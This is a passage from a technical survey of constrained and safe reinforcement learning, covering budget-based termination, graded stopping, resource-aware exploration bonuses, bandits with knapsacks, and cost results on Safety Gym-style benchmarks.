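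Ending the episode is not enough to prevent overspending if the agent loses only its future reward. Suppose the fast-and-slow robot has used up its 5 collisions, and a sixth ends the episode with no further penalty. Going fast earns an extra 0.6 but carries a 10 per cent risk of losing all future reward, so it is worthwhile when less than 6 points remain. The robot maximises its expected reward by going fast for the last nine steps, which leads to a sixth collision 61 per cent of the time. An end reward below −6 would make going slow the better choice at every step. If the budget is a battery, the extra penalty may be unnecessary, because running flat on the last step does no harm.

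### What the knapsack guarantee covers

The previous method of tracking collisions during learning treated every combination of state and collision count as a new state to explore. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this extra learning. The remaining budget always falls by exactly the cost of the step, so the agent only has to learn how likely each cost is for each state and action. With $d$ budgets, their optimistic algorithm has regret of at most about

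$$H\sqrt{dSAK}$$

over $K$ episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The size of the budget appears only in a logarithm. With three budgets of 100 units each, treating every combination as a separate state would multiply the regret bound by about 1,000. In the new bound, the three budgets contribute a factor of only $\sqrt3$, apart from the logarithms.

Unlike the bound for OptPess-LP, this one doesn't divide by the slack. The agent is allowed to overspend and lose the rest of the episode, so it doesn't have to prove that a policy is safe before trying it. The guarantee therefore limits how much reward the agent loses while learning, but not how many episodes end in overspending.

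The algorithm also plans for every possible remaining budget, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of budgets. Costs must be multiples of a fixed unit and can take only finitely many values. Otherwise, a tiny difference in the remaining budget could determine whether the agent can take a valuable action without exceeding the budget, and the agent would need unlimited data to estimate the costs precisely enough. Chen and colleagues suggest allowing a small overspend and rounding the costs, as McMahan and Zhu do when planning.

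### Graded stopping

Hard stopping, where any violation cuts off all future reward, can fail when a robot has many limits to respect. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 limits, including ones on torque, joint speed and the force of each footfall. With hard stopping, the robot earned no reward. The researchers suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives any reward to learn from.

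They replaced this rule with a graded one. If $v_i$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$ and $v_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, the probability of termination is

$$\delta=\max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_i}{v_i^{\max}}\right).$$

The algorithm multiplies the present reward and all later ones by $1-\delta$, but the robot keeps moving. A small violation removes less reward than a large one, so the robot gets more reward if it reduces the violation. $p_i$ is 1 for limits on collisions and foot forces. For the other limits, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can break them at first while it learns to walk.

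With this rule, the robot earned an average reward of 682.9 over four training runs and exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A method that adds penalties to the training objective earned 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8 per cent of the time. A real robot using the graded policy got past 79 per cent of the obstacles on a course of stairs, a slope and a platform.

Graded stopping remains in use. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies it to spacecraft that catch tumbling objects, citing the chance to recover from a mistake as an advantage. The drawback is that, as *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out, the best policy will generally keep some violations if they gain more reward than the risk of termination takes away. For an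 agent that earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.99, a 5 per cent chance of termination is equivalent to losing about 5 points, so the agent should accept a violation that gains more than that. Near the end of a task with a real deadline, little future reward remains, so the same risk takes away almost nothing.

### Stochastic decision horizons

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* works out what problem this kind of method solves. Each step has a continuation factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies both the reward and the discount factor. In the experiments it is

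$$\alpha=e^{-\lambda c},$$

where $c$ is the size of the violation and $\lambda$ sets how strict the rule is. A step without a violation has a factor of 1. If the discount factor is 0.99 and every step has a factor of 0.9, the combined discount factor is 0.891. The effective horizon falls from 100 steps to

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99\times0.9}\approx 9.$$

The agent then gives little weight to rewards more than a few steps away, so it benefits from returning to behaviour that stays within the limits.

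One can read $\alpha$ as the probability of surviving the step. The method then corresponds to maximising reward subject to a chosen minimum probability of surviving until a random time. With a Lagrangian method, the multiplier on the survival constraint becomes a constant bonus added to every step's reward. For a fixed bonus, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a variable discount factor.

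Rewards must not be negative, because the agent would then benefit from a shorter horizon. If every step brings a penalty of 1, an agent that respects the limits expects a total of −100. With a factor of 0.9 at every step, the total is only −8.3, so the agent would gain by breaking the limits. For tasks with negative rewards, the researchers add a positive constant.

The simulator keeps running after a violation, so the agent can learn how to recover. This reduces the problem of limited state visitation, but it also removes the cap that actually stopping would place on each episode's cost.

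### A humanoid with 90 muscles

The main test of decision horizons used simulated human bodies that learned to walk with little effort, the most detailed of which had 90 muscles. The limits covered walking speed, the force of each foot on the ground, joint torques and the share of muscles in use at once. Breaking a limit means the gait has become unnatural, not that a budget has run out. The rival method, Effort Weight Adaptation (EWA), keeps adjusting how much low effort counts in the reward.

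The researchers trained each method for 100 million steps with three random seeds and regularly compared the gait with recordings of healthy people. The best match was 62.9 per cent with decision horizons, after 21 million steps, and 64.6 per cent with EWA, after 90 million. Training was also steadier with decision horizons.

The figures of 21 and 90 million steps show when each method produced its best result among evaluations throughout training. Neither method was trained to match human gait, so the difference doesn't mean that one learns four times as fast, and the researchers warn against treating the figures as convergence times or sample complexities. Decision horizons also peaked earlier on two simpler bodies, after 4 million steps compared with 20 million on one and 31 million compared with 41 million on the other. However, the researchers had first searched extensively for limits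 that led to a natural gait.

### When decision horizons don't control total cost

A continuation factor can't always replace a budget, because it depends only on the current state and action. If an agent can reach the same state with its budget intact or already used up, the same action may stay within the budget in one case and exceed it in the other, yet the factor is the same in both.

Ending the episode also limits how much a very large violation can matter. Suppose an agent sometimes takes a single costly action, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the probability of survival is 0.9. If the action costs 10, the agent takes it in about 12 per cent of episodes, for an average cost of 1.2. If it costs 1,000, the agent takes it in 10 per cent of episodes, for an average cost of 100. The survival probability is the same because a cost of 10 already removes most of the future reward, so a larger cost can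 remove little more.

Survival does determine average cost if the total cost up to the random end time follows an exponential distribution with mean $\tau$. The probability of survival is then $1/(1+\lambda\tau)$. With $\lambda=0.2$, keeping the average cost below 25 is equivalent to keeping the probability of survival above one in six. The total cost can follow this distribution only if the agent has incurred some cost by the end time in practically every episode.

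The researchers tested decision horizons on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer suite similar to Safety Gym, with an average budget of 25 per episode. They ran two algorithms with five random seeds each. VT-MPO assumes that the agent keeps making decisions after its reward stops, while AS-SAC assumes that its decisions stop too. After a million steps, VT-MPO was within the budget on six tasks and AS-SAC on five. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with a speed limit, AS-SAC earned a reward of 2,608 with a cost of 0.2, while CPO earned 1,163 with a cost of 18.2.

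Both algorithms went over budget on two navigation tasks. On PointGoal, where a robot moves to a goal past hazards, their costs were 59.6 and 57.6. On CarButton, where a car has to press the right buttons, they were 303 and 311. With three million steps, AS-SAC's cost on PointGoal fell to 23.3, just within the budget. On CarButton it fell to 4.0, but the agent's reward was close to zero before and after the extra training.

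To see whether the theory could have predicted this, the researchers examined the costs of agents trained without a limit. The costs in HalfCheetah came close to the special case, while those in CarButton did not. This check is only a rough guide, because the distribution of costs changes with the policy and agents still met the budget on some tasks that failed the check.

The strictness setting $\lambda$ is also hard to use as a substitute for a budget. With AS-SAC on HalfCheetah, raising $\lambda$ from 0.005 to 0.05 reduced the cost from 975 to 2.2, and no tested value in between used most of the budget of 25 without exceeding it. On CarButton, the cost was 77 at $\lambda=0.05$, zero at 0.1 and 143 at 0.2, so a stricter setting did not reliably lower it.

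## What if exploration itself uses up the resource?

If the resource is a battery or a stock of parts, exploring early leaves less for exploring later, and once it runs out, the agent can't try anything else that needs it. How the agent should deal with this depends on whether it gets a fresh supply every episode or has to make one supply last for all of training.

### A fresh supply every episode

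Wang, Pan and colleagues (2022) study the first case in *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning*. They add the remaining amount of each resource to the state. Sauté RL does the same with a budget, and *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does it for language-model agents with limited tokens or tool calls. The agent can see how much is left but has to learn how much each action uses. The remaining amount also determines which actions are available. For example, a robot that has run out of parcels can still drive but can't deliver anything.

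The hard part in this setting is learning what the resource is good for before it runs out. Staying within the budget is easy, because the environment blocks any action that needs more of the resource than the agent has left. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) uses the same rule and reports that no method it tested under the rule exceeded the budget.

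If nothing refills the resource during an episode, the amount left, $I(s)$, can only stay the same or fall:

$$I(s_{t+1})\le I(s_t).$$

An agent with 3 parcels can therefore never reach a state in which it has 4. Suppose there are 100 places and the agent starts with 10 parcels. Each combination of a place and a number of parcels from 0 to 10 is a state, so there are 1,100 states. With 3 parcels left, the agent can reach at most 400 of them, and with none left, at most 100.

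Wang and colleagues show the effect in Delivery Mountain Car. The underpowered car from the earlier tests now starts with 10 units of goods. It can unload up to 1 unit per step and earns 100 points for each unit it unloads at the top of the hill. They trained it with PPO, with soft actor-critic (SAC), and with Surprise, a method that adds a curiosity bonus for outcomes the agent's model predicted badly. All three could get the car to the top, but by then it had unloaded everything lower down and had nothing left to deliver.

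On average, the goods ran out after 20 steps with PPO, 26 with Surprise and 73 with SAC. A car that unloaded a random amount at every step, averaging half a unit, would also run out after about 20 steps. Curiosity seems to have made the goods run out faster, since the Surprise agent also learned with SAC but ran out almost three times as fast as SAC alone. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because an ordinary curiosity bonus doesn't depend on how many states the agent can still reach afterwards.

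### The resource-aware exploration bonus

Their remedy is to multiply the curiosity bonus by a factor that falls as the resource runs down. The agent trains on

$$r+\beta\,\frac{I(s)+\alpha}{I_{\max}+\alpha}\times\text{novelty},$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $I_{\max}$ is the starting amount, $\beta$ sets the weight of the whole bonus and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With 10 units at the start and $\alpha=2$, the factor is $12/12=1$ at first, $6/12=0.5$ when 4 units remain and $2/12\approx0.17$ when none do.

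This gives the agent a reason to save the resource. Each unit unloaded lowers the factor by 1/12 for the rest of the episode. If 60 more steps would bring a novelty of 1 each, unloading one unit now reduces the total by 5, ignoring discounting, so the agent should unload it only if it expects to gain at least that much by doing so here. The loss shrinks towards the end of the episode, as the value of a spare collision did for the fast-and-slow robot. It also shrinks from one episode to the next as the environment becomes familiar and there is less novelty to lose.

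A larger $\alpha$ makes the agent conserve resources less. Wang and colleagues set it to a quarter of the starting amount for goods, so the factor falls to 0.2 when the goods are gone. For electricity, which every action uses, they set it to 2.5 times the starting amount, so the factor never falls below 0.71. When a task has two resources, they multiply the two factors. An agent with half its goods and half its electricity left would receive $0.6\times0.86\approx0.51$ of the full bonus.

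### Tests on nine tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the bonus on nine tasks. They used three bodies (the mountain car, a two-legged runner and a four-legged "ant"), each with one task that limited electricity, one that limited goods and one that limited both. The agent had to find an unknown destination and received no reward until it got there or, in the delivery tasks, until it unloaded goods there. In the tasks with limited electricity, the agent started with twice as much electricity as a trained agent had used without a limit.

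They compared it with SAC, four exploration methods including Surprise, and a Lagrangian method with resource use as the cost. There were at least five runs per method. The resource-aware bonus did clearly better on several of the harder tasks, and the gain was largest on Delivery Ant, where the ant starts with four units of goods:

| Method | Training steps | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-aware bonus | 100,000 | 11.13 |
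| Lagrangian method | 1,000,000 | 5.65 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2.15 |
| Surprise | 1,000,000 | 1.25 |
| Other exploration methods | 1,000,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

With a tenth of the training, the new method scored almost twice as much as the best rival. A delivery earns 100 points and ends the episode, so the new method's average score of 11.13 corresponds to about one delivery in nine episodes. The tenfold gain is in how soon the agent began to succeed, though it still failed in most episodes at that stage.

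On Delivery Ant, the agent struggled to do better than random when Wang and colleagues removed either the novelty or the resource factor from the bonus. Without the novelty factor, the bonus rewards the agent only for keeping its goods, so the agent tends not to unload them. Adding a separate reward for leftover resources to the curiosity bonus also worked badly. The two rewards can differ greatly in scale, and results depended heavily on their weights. The multiplied version worked about equally well for $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and over a wide range of $\alpha$.

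On Delivery Mountain Car, the goods lasted 118 steps on average with the new bonus. The agent with the bonus also tried unloading at a wider range of positions and speeds, while the other agents kept unloading at the same ones.

The theory gives less support than the experiments. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states, a learner's regret still grows only with the square root of the number of steps when its exploration bonus has a varying weight. This bound is no better than the one without weights, so it doesn't explain the gain. The theorem also requires every weight to be at least 1, whereas the resource factor is at most 1. With $\alpha=2$ and 10 units, the factor can cut the bonus to a sixth, which might be too small to correct a low estimate of a good action. Making the underlying bonus six times as large would satisfy the theorem, because the weights would then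 run from 1 to 6, but it would loosen the bound.

### When saving delays learning

All the tasks favour saving resources. The destination is some distance from the start, so anything the agent unloads early is wasted, and the tasks with limited electricity give up to 100 extra points for unused charge. In other kinds of tasks, saving resources would slow the agent down.

Suppose the agent gets ten keys per episode, and ten locked boxes stand next to the starting point. The same box contains a prize in every episode. An agent that uses all its keys straight away finds the prize in the first episode. One that tries a single key per episode takes 5.5 episodes on average. It gains nothing by keeping the other nine, because the next episode brings ten new ones. If the boxes were at the far end of a building full of other locks, an agent that used its keys on the first ten locks would have none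 left for the boxes, so saving keys would help.

An agent can't know at first which kind of task it faces, since it has to use the resource to learn what it does. The multiplied bonus should limit the delay in the first kind, because once the agent has seen everything it can see without using a key, it loses little novelty by using one. This might fail in a very random environment. The practical version of the Surprise bonus rewards any outcome to which the model assigns a low probability, so random events remain surprising however much the agent learns, and the agent would still lose a lot of novelty by using a key.

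*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that even a small penalty for exploring can do harm. Its agents had to explore and then remember what they had found. With a small penalty on exploratory actions, they learned to stay where they were, even though the penalty left the best policy unchanged. Adding either of two novelty bonuses fixed this. A penalty is a different mechanism from a shrinking bonus, but the result suggests that a rule for saving the resource should leave a strong incentive to explore.

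### Restocking and refilling

The agent can carry what it has learned into the next episode, but not its unused resources. Cheung and Li (2025), in *Episodic Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks under Conversion Models*, analyse problems like pricing perishable goods in a shop. The shop receives new stock at the start of each season, in varying amounts. Customers arrive one at a time, and the shop sees some facts about each one and offers a price without knowing how likely the customer is to accept.

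The algorithm estimates what an item would be worth later in the season, for every possible amount of stock left, by working backwards from the last customer. It then chooses prices optimistically. Suppose an item would be worth £2 if the shop kept it, and the chance of selling it to the present customer for £5 is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The algorithm uses the higher chance for the revenue and the lower one for the loss of stock, which gives a value of

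$$0.4\times5-0.2\times2=£1.60.$$

If the true chance is 0.3, the offer is worth only £0.90, and the shop finds this out by making the offer. Cheung and Li prove that the average shortfall per season approaches zero as the number of seasons grows, however many kinds of customer there are. Earlier algorithms for a single season don't have this guarantee.

Some resources can also increase during an episode, like the charge of the can-collecting robot. Running low is then less serious, because the agent can get back to states with more of the resource. *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2026) assumes a fallback action, such as pausing operations, that always restores some of every resource. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an experiment in which agents need energy to move and get it by catching prey, but receive no direct reward for doing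 so. The experiment would test whether curiosity and similar drives are enough to make them keep their energy stable.

### Bandits with knapsacks

If the shop can never restock, every sale it makes while testing prices leaves it with less to sell later. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced a general model of this case. A bandit is a learning problem with a single state, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions. In this model, each action brings a random reward and uses up random amounts of one or more resources. The process stops when the total use of any resource exceeds its budget. Time is one of the resources, and every step uses one unit of it.

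Suppose the shop has 100 items and expects 2,000 customers. Everyone would pay £1, and one customer in ten would pay £5. At £1, the shop earns £1 per customer but sells out after 100 customers, for a total of £100. At £5, it earns an average of only £0.50 per customer but has enough customers to sell everything, for a total of £500. An agent that compared rewards per step would choose £1, the wrong price.

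Testing uses up stock as well as time. If the shop offers the first 40 customers the lower price, it earns £40 and has 60 items left, which it can sell for £300 in total. It ends up £160 worse off than if it had sold all 100 items at the higher price, although the test involved only 2 per cent of its customers.

Another difficulty is that the best policy may have to combine several actions. Badanidiyuru and colleagues give an example in which each action uses its own resource and earns 1 point per unit. With three actions and 100 units of each resource, the agent earns 100 points if it sticks to one action and 300 if it alternates among all three. The agent therefore has to search among mixtures of actions, as in a constrained MDP.

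One of their two algorithms maintains a weight for each resource, much like a Lagrangian method. It picks the action with the highest ratio of reward to weighted resource use, using optimistic estimates of both. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) describes a related method that uses the same kind of optimistic estimates in a linear program.

Suppose there are $m$ actions, the smallest budget is $B$ and the best policy would earn $\text{OPT}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret as a share of $\text{OPT}$ is at most

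$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\text{OPT}}}+\sqrt{\frac{m}{B}},$$

and no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithms. With 10 actions, the second term is 10 per cent for a budget of 1,000 units and 1 per cent for a budget of 100,000.

A larger supply helps because the agent can use a smaller share of it on tests. Suppose the agent has two actions, one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and each try uses one unit. The agent tests both equally often and then sticks with the one that did better. With 100 units, it should test each action about 13 times, which uses a quarter of the supply. With 10,000 units, it should test each about 100 times, which uses 2 per cent.

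### One budget for all of training

*Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) extended the model to tasks with many states. The agent has one run of up to $T$ steps, with no resets, which stops early if any resource runs out. In every state, the agent can take a null action, which earns no reward and uses no resources.

Combining actions is harder when the agent has to move between states to take them. If the best plan divides the agent's time between two places, it loses time on every journey, but if it switches too rarely, it may use too much of one resource before it corrects the balance. Cheung's algorithm therefore waits until the resource prices have changed by a set amount before it plans again. Without this delay, the method's average loss may never approach zero.

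With the delay, total regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so halving the average regret per step takes about eight times as many steps. The result assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out pits it can't leave, and that the budget grows in proportion to $T$.

*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) studies the same kind of budget with resets. The agent has $K$ episodes and a total budget of $B$ for all of them. Only the total matters, so signed violation is the right measure, whereas Chen and colleagues' knapsack rule renews the budget for every episode. The agent can choose a null action at the start of an episode to skip it without using any of the budget.

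Like Efroni and colleagues' OptCMDP-bonus, the algorithm plans each episode with optimistic estimates and a linear program. It keeps the estimated cost of each episode's policy to at most

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)B}{K},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\text{error allowance}}{B}.$$

The error allowance is a bound on how far total cost could exceed the plan because of estimation errors and chance. If there are several resources, the algorithm uses the smallest budget to calculate $\varepsilon$. Suppose the agent has 1,000 units for 100 episodes and the allowance is 200. Then $\varepsilon=0.2$, and the agent plans to use

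$$\frac{0.8\times1{,}000}{100}=8$$

units per episode instead of 10. The plans add up to 800 units, so the agent stays within 1,000 even if it goes over them by the full 200. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for strict feasibility uses the same combination of optimistic costs and a smaller budget.

The smaller budget also limits the agent's reward. The agent could meet this budget by following the best policy in 80 per cent of episodes and skipping the rest. If an episode has 20 steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, skipping a fifth of the episodes loses at most 4 points per episode on average. The same allowance of 200 also covers reward lost through learning, which adds at most 2 points per episode, for a total loss of at most 6.

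The loss shrinks as training gets longer because the allowance grows only with $\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many episodes and 100 times the budget, the allowance would rise from 200 to about 2,000 out of a budget of 100,000, and the agent could plan for 9.8 units per episode.

An allowance of 200 is much smaller than the proof provides for, however. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Brantley and colleagues' bound is

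$$H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}.$$

With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the allowance is about $6{,}300\sqrt K$. Below about 400,000 episodes, this is more than the agent could use even at the maximum of one unit per step, or $10K$ in total. The theorem requires a budget larger than the allowance, so for these shorter training runs it applies only to budgets the agent could never exhaust. An operator with a smaller budget would have to choose the allowance by experiment and would lose the guarantee.

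The formula also keeps the same target per episode however much of the budget the agent has used. If the agent in the example used only 300 units in the first 50 episodes, it would have 700 left for the other 50 but would still plan for 8 per episode. An operator could recalculate the target from time to time, though the proof doesn't cover this.

### What the experiments tested

Brantley and colleagues tested their algorithm on two small grid tasks with 30-step episodes. In one, a Mars rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks. In the other, the agent had to push a box to a goal while keeping it out of corners. A random action replaced the agent's choice 10 per cent of the time. Over ten runs, the algorithm met the constraints and earned a good reward after far fewer episodes than two earlier methods that don't explore systematically, and it used much less of its resource in total.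 On the rover task, it also needed far fewer episodes than Cheung's algorithm, which the researchers could run only after linking the end of each episode to the start.

These experiments limited the average cost per episode, and the researchers knew of no benchmark with a single budget for all of training. The experiments therefore support optimistic exploration but leave the tightened budget untested. They also replaced the exact linear program with an approximate Lagrangian method.

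McMahan and Zhu point out that in such frameworks, a budget on the learning process doesn't constrain the agent's final policy. An operator who plans to keep using that policy needs a separate budget for it.

### Spending now or saving for later

These guarantees for a single budget assume the environment's rules stay the same throughout training. If the rules can change, the agent also has to guess whether its resources will be worth more later. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the "spend-or-save" dilemma in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*.

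Suppose an agent has 100 units of a resource for 200 steps and can use at most one unit per step. In the first 100 steps, each unit earns 0.5 points. In the last 100, each unit will earn either 1 point or nothing, and the agent can't tell which in advance. If it uses $x$ units in the first half and the later rate turns out to be 1, it earns $0.5x$ points less than the best possible total of 100. If the later rate is zero, it earns $50-0.5x$ points less than the best possible total of 50. The safest choice is to use 50 units in each half, which loses 25 points either way. Doubling the steps and units doubles the loss, so the loss per step never shrinks. Braverman and colleagues note that every algorithm that keeps to its budget faces this problem in the worst case.

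The agent can do better if it competes only with strategies that spend at a similar pace. Braverman and colleagues fix a spending schedule and consider $F$ candidate strategies, each of whose total spending always stays within $D$ units of the schedule. Their algorithm's regret compared with the best of these is at most about

$$(D+\sqrt T)\sqrt{\log F},$$

and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the agent can see the reward and cost of each action before it chooses, the $\sqrt T$ disappears. The proof assumes that rewards are at most a fixed multiple of costs, and that the agent finds out after each step what every action would have earned.

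In the example, an even schedule uses half a unit per step. A strategy that uses everything in the first half is 50 units ahead of this schedule after 100 steps, and one that waits for the second half is 50 units behind. For both strategies, $D=50$, a quarter of the 200 steps, so the bound is too loose to be useful. A strategy that uses one unit every second step is never more than half a unit from the schedule, so the agent can do almost as well as that strategy however the rewards change.

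This model has no states, so the agent's actions affect its future only through the budget. *Online Resource Allocation in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies a related problem in which each request for service is an episode with several steps. The agent knows how much of its long-term budget is left, but not what later episodes will offer or how much of the budget they will use.

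## What happens to costs during training in benchmark experiments?

An agent whose final policy stays within its budget may have gone over it thousands of times while learning. Researchers usually measure these overruns on simulated robots. Many of the tests come from Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, or from later suites based on it.

### Safety Gym and the cost rate

Safety Gym has a simple robot called Point that turns and moves on a flat surface, a wheeled robot called Car and a four-legged one called Doggo. Depending on the task, the robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box to targets, one after another. Danger zones and fragile objects lie in the way, in a new random layout every episode. The reward measures progress on the task, and a separate cost is 1 for any step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

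In the original experiments, every episode lasted 1,000 steps and the limit on average cost was 25 per episode, so the robot could be unsafe on 2.5 per cent of its steps on average. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. An agent that exactly met the limit throughout would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the average cost per step, or cost rate. A rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. They count every cost, even those within the limit, because an unsafe step does the same harm either way. They note that the cost rate can hide a bad start if the run is very long, and that an agent whose costs swing up and down can have the same rate as a steady one.

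### Constrained policy optimisation and Lagrangian methods

At each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) searches only policies close to the current one. It selects the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. If no nearby policy is within the limit, it reduces cost as much as possible, regardless of reward.

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and of TRPO, an older algorithm that also limits how far each update can change the policy. The figures below are averages over 18 tasks, scaled so that ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, scores 1. Excess cost is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

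| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian method | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian method | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but it removed only about 40 per cent of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that misses the limit below any agent that meets it, so by their standard CPO did worse. They attribute its remaining excess cost to approximation errors in its updates. The result contradicts the paper that introduced CPO, although that paper also used a learned predictor of failures, which Ray and colleagues left out. They tuned each algorithm by hand and ran three random seeds per task.

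An agent can meet the cost limit without learning the task. On the Doggo tasks, the Lagrangian agents earned at most about 5 per cent of PPO's reward. Ordinary PPO learned to walk, so the robot was not too hard to control.

### The same limit on different tasks

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated the suite, adding more robots and tasks such as running under a speed limit. It also introduced a library of 16 safe learning algorithms. The cost limit of 25 remains common, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also used it.

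How much an agent can achieve within a given cost limit depends heavily on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a limit of 20 to six tasks. PPO with a Lagrangian method earned a reward of 23.5 on the Goal task at an average cost of 20.7. On Push and Button, it earned only 1.8 and 2.6 at about the same cost, and the other three methods earned no more than 2 on either task. All the methods scored too low on these two tasks for a useful comparison. Researchers therefore often set a separate limit for each task, which keeps the comparison informative but means that staying "within the limit" represents different levels of safety on different tasks.

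Methods that learn faster can also exceed the cost budget by more during training. *CRAX* (2026) measures this overshoot as a fraction of the budget, averaged over training and ten random seeds. P3O, a method related to CPO, learned faster than two Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks. It also had the largest overshoot on seven of the eight, and on a running humanoid its average overshoot was larger than the budget. P3O steadily raises its penalty on cost to a fixed maximum, and the low penalty early in training could explain both the faster learning and the larger overshoot.

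### A limit of zero

For a robot working near people, even 25 collisions per 1,000 steps would be unacceptable. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) therefore set the limit to zero in *SB-TRPO*. They argue that a positive limit confuses the safety requirement with a setting that researchers adjust to make an algorithm work.

A cost limit of zero causes problems for both of the usual methods, Lagrangian methods and CPO. Cost can never be below the limit, so a Lagrangian method can only raise the penalty weight on cost. If the weight starts too low, the agent stays unsafe for a long time, and if it rises too high, the agent becomes too cautious and stays that way. CPO spends much of its time reducing cost without regard to reward.

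An example adapted from Wagner and colleagues shows how this can trap CPO. A robot can stay where it is or go through a door. On the other side, one action is safe and earns a reward, while another may cause a collision. As long as the robot sometimes takes the risky action, going through the door more often raises its expected cost, so CPO never makes it go through more often than it did at the start. If the robot began by going through half the time, it can never earn more than half the best possible reward.

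SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a set fraction of the largest available cost reduction (75 per cent in the main experiments). It can use the rest of the permitted policy change to improve reward. In the example, the agent can therefore learn the safe action behind the door instead of avoiding the door.

Wagner and colleagues compared it with ten other algorithms on seven tasks, training each for 20 million steps with five random seeds. They report the share of episodes with no cost at all and a "safe reward", which counts any episode with a cost as zero. Some of the results were:

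| Method | Car driving in a circle | Point robot reaching goals | Hopper with a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5, 99% safe | 1.6, 68% safe | 860, 100% safe |
| PPO with a Lagrangian method | 7.5, 86% safe | 1.3, 47% safe | 510, 58% safe |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian method | 11, 81% safe | 0.09, 79% safe | 72, 60% safe |
| CPO | 0.96, 99% safe | −1.3, 86% safe | 880, 100% safe |

SB-TRPO combined safety and reward well on all three tasks, but CPO did equally well on Hopper. On the harder navigation tasks, no method came close to avoiding every violation.

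The researchers also gave the other algorithms a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, these agents became much less safe and earned little more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but the agents were again clearly less safe. So allowing some violations doesn't always help an agent make progress.

These results describe policies at the end of training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm, and they do not address safe exploration.

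### Unsafe steps in a row

On the goal-reaching task, SB-TRPO's average cost was 18 per episode, which would meet the usual limit of 25. But 68 per cent of episodes had no cost, so the others must have averaged about 56. The average also doesn't show how unsafe steps are spread within an episode. A cost of 25 could mean that a robot touched the edge of a danger zone 25 times, or that it drove in once and stayed for 25 steps.

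In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed a measure that separates these cases. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch of training episodes and average these values within each third of training. They can also restrict the average to the worst batches. In an episode of 50 steps, eight unsafe steps in a row score 0.16, while eight unsafe steps with no more than three in a row score at most 0.06.

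One experiment used a small task in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. In the hardest version, CPO had the same cost rate, 0.11, as WCSAC, an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes. But on the measure of consecutive unsafe steps, CPO scored 0.20 and WCSAC 0.50 in the last third of training, equivalent to 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row. WCSAC had these longer unsafe stretches during training even though its final policy had almost no cost and CPO's was over the limit.

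An agent with a low score can still be unsafe. TRPO with a Lagrangian method scored 0.19 in the same period because it followed the shortest route, straight through the forbidden zone. This took 9 steps every time, nearly twice the limit.

The measure also helps when episodes vary in length. If a one-legged robot breaks its speed limit on every step and falls after 20 steps, its cost is 20, which is within a cost limit of 25. A robot that stays up for 1,000 steps and breaks the speed limit on 50 of them exceeds the cost limit, even though it is safe 95 per cent of the time. Eckel and colleagues found signs of this problem on Hopper. Early in training, TRPO with a Lagrangian method had lower costs per episode than SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter, and it scored worse on their measure (0.85, compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB).

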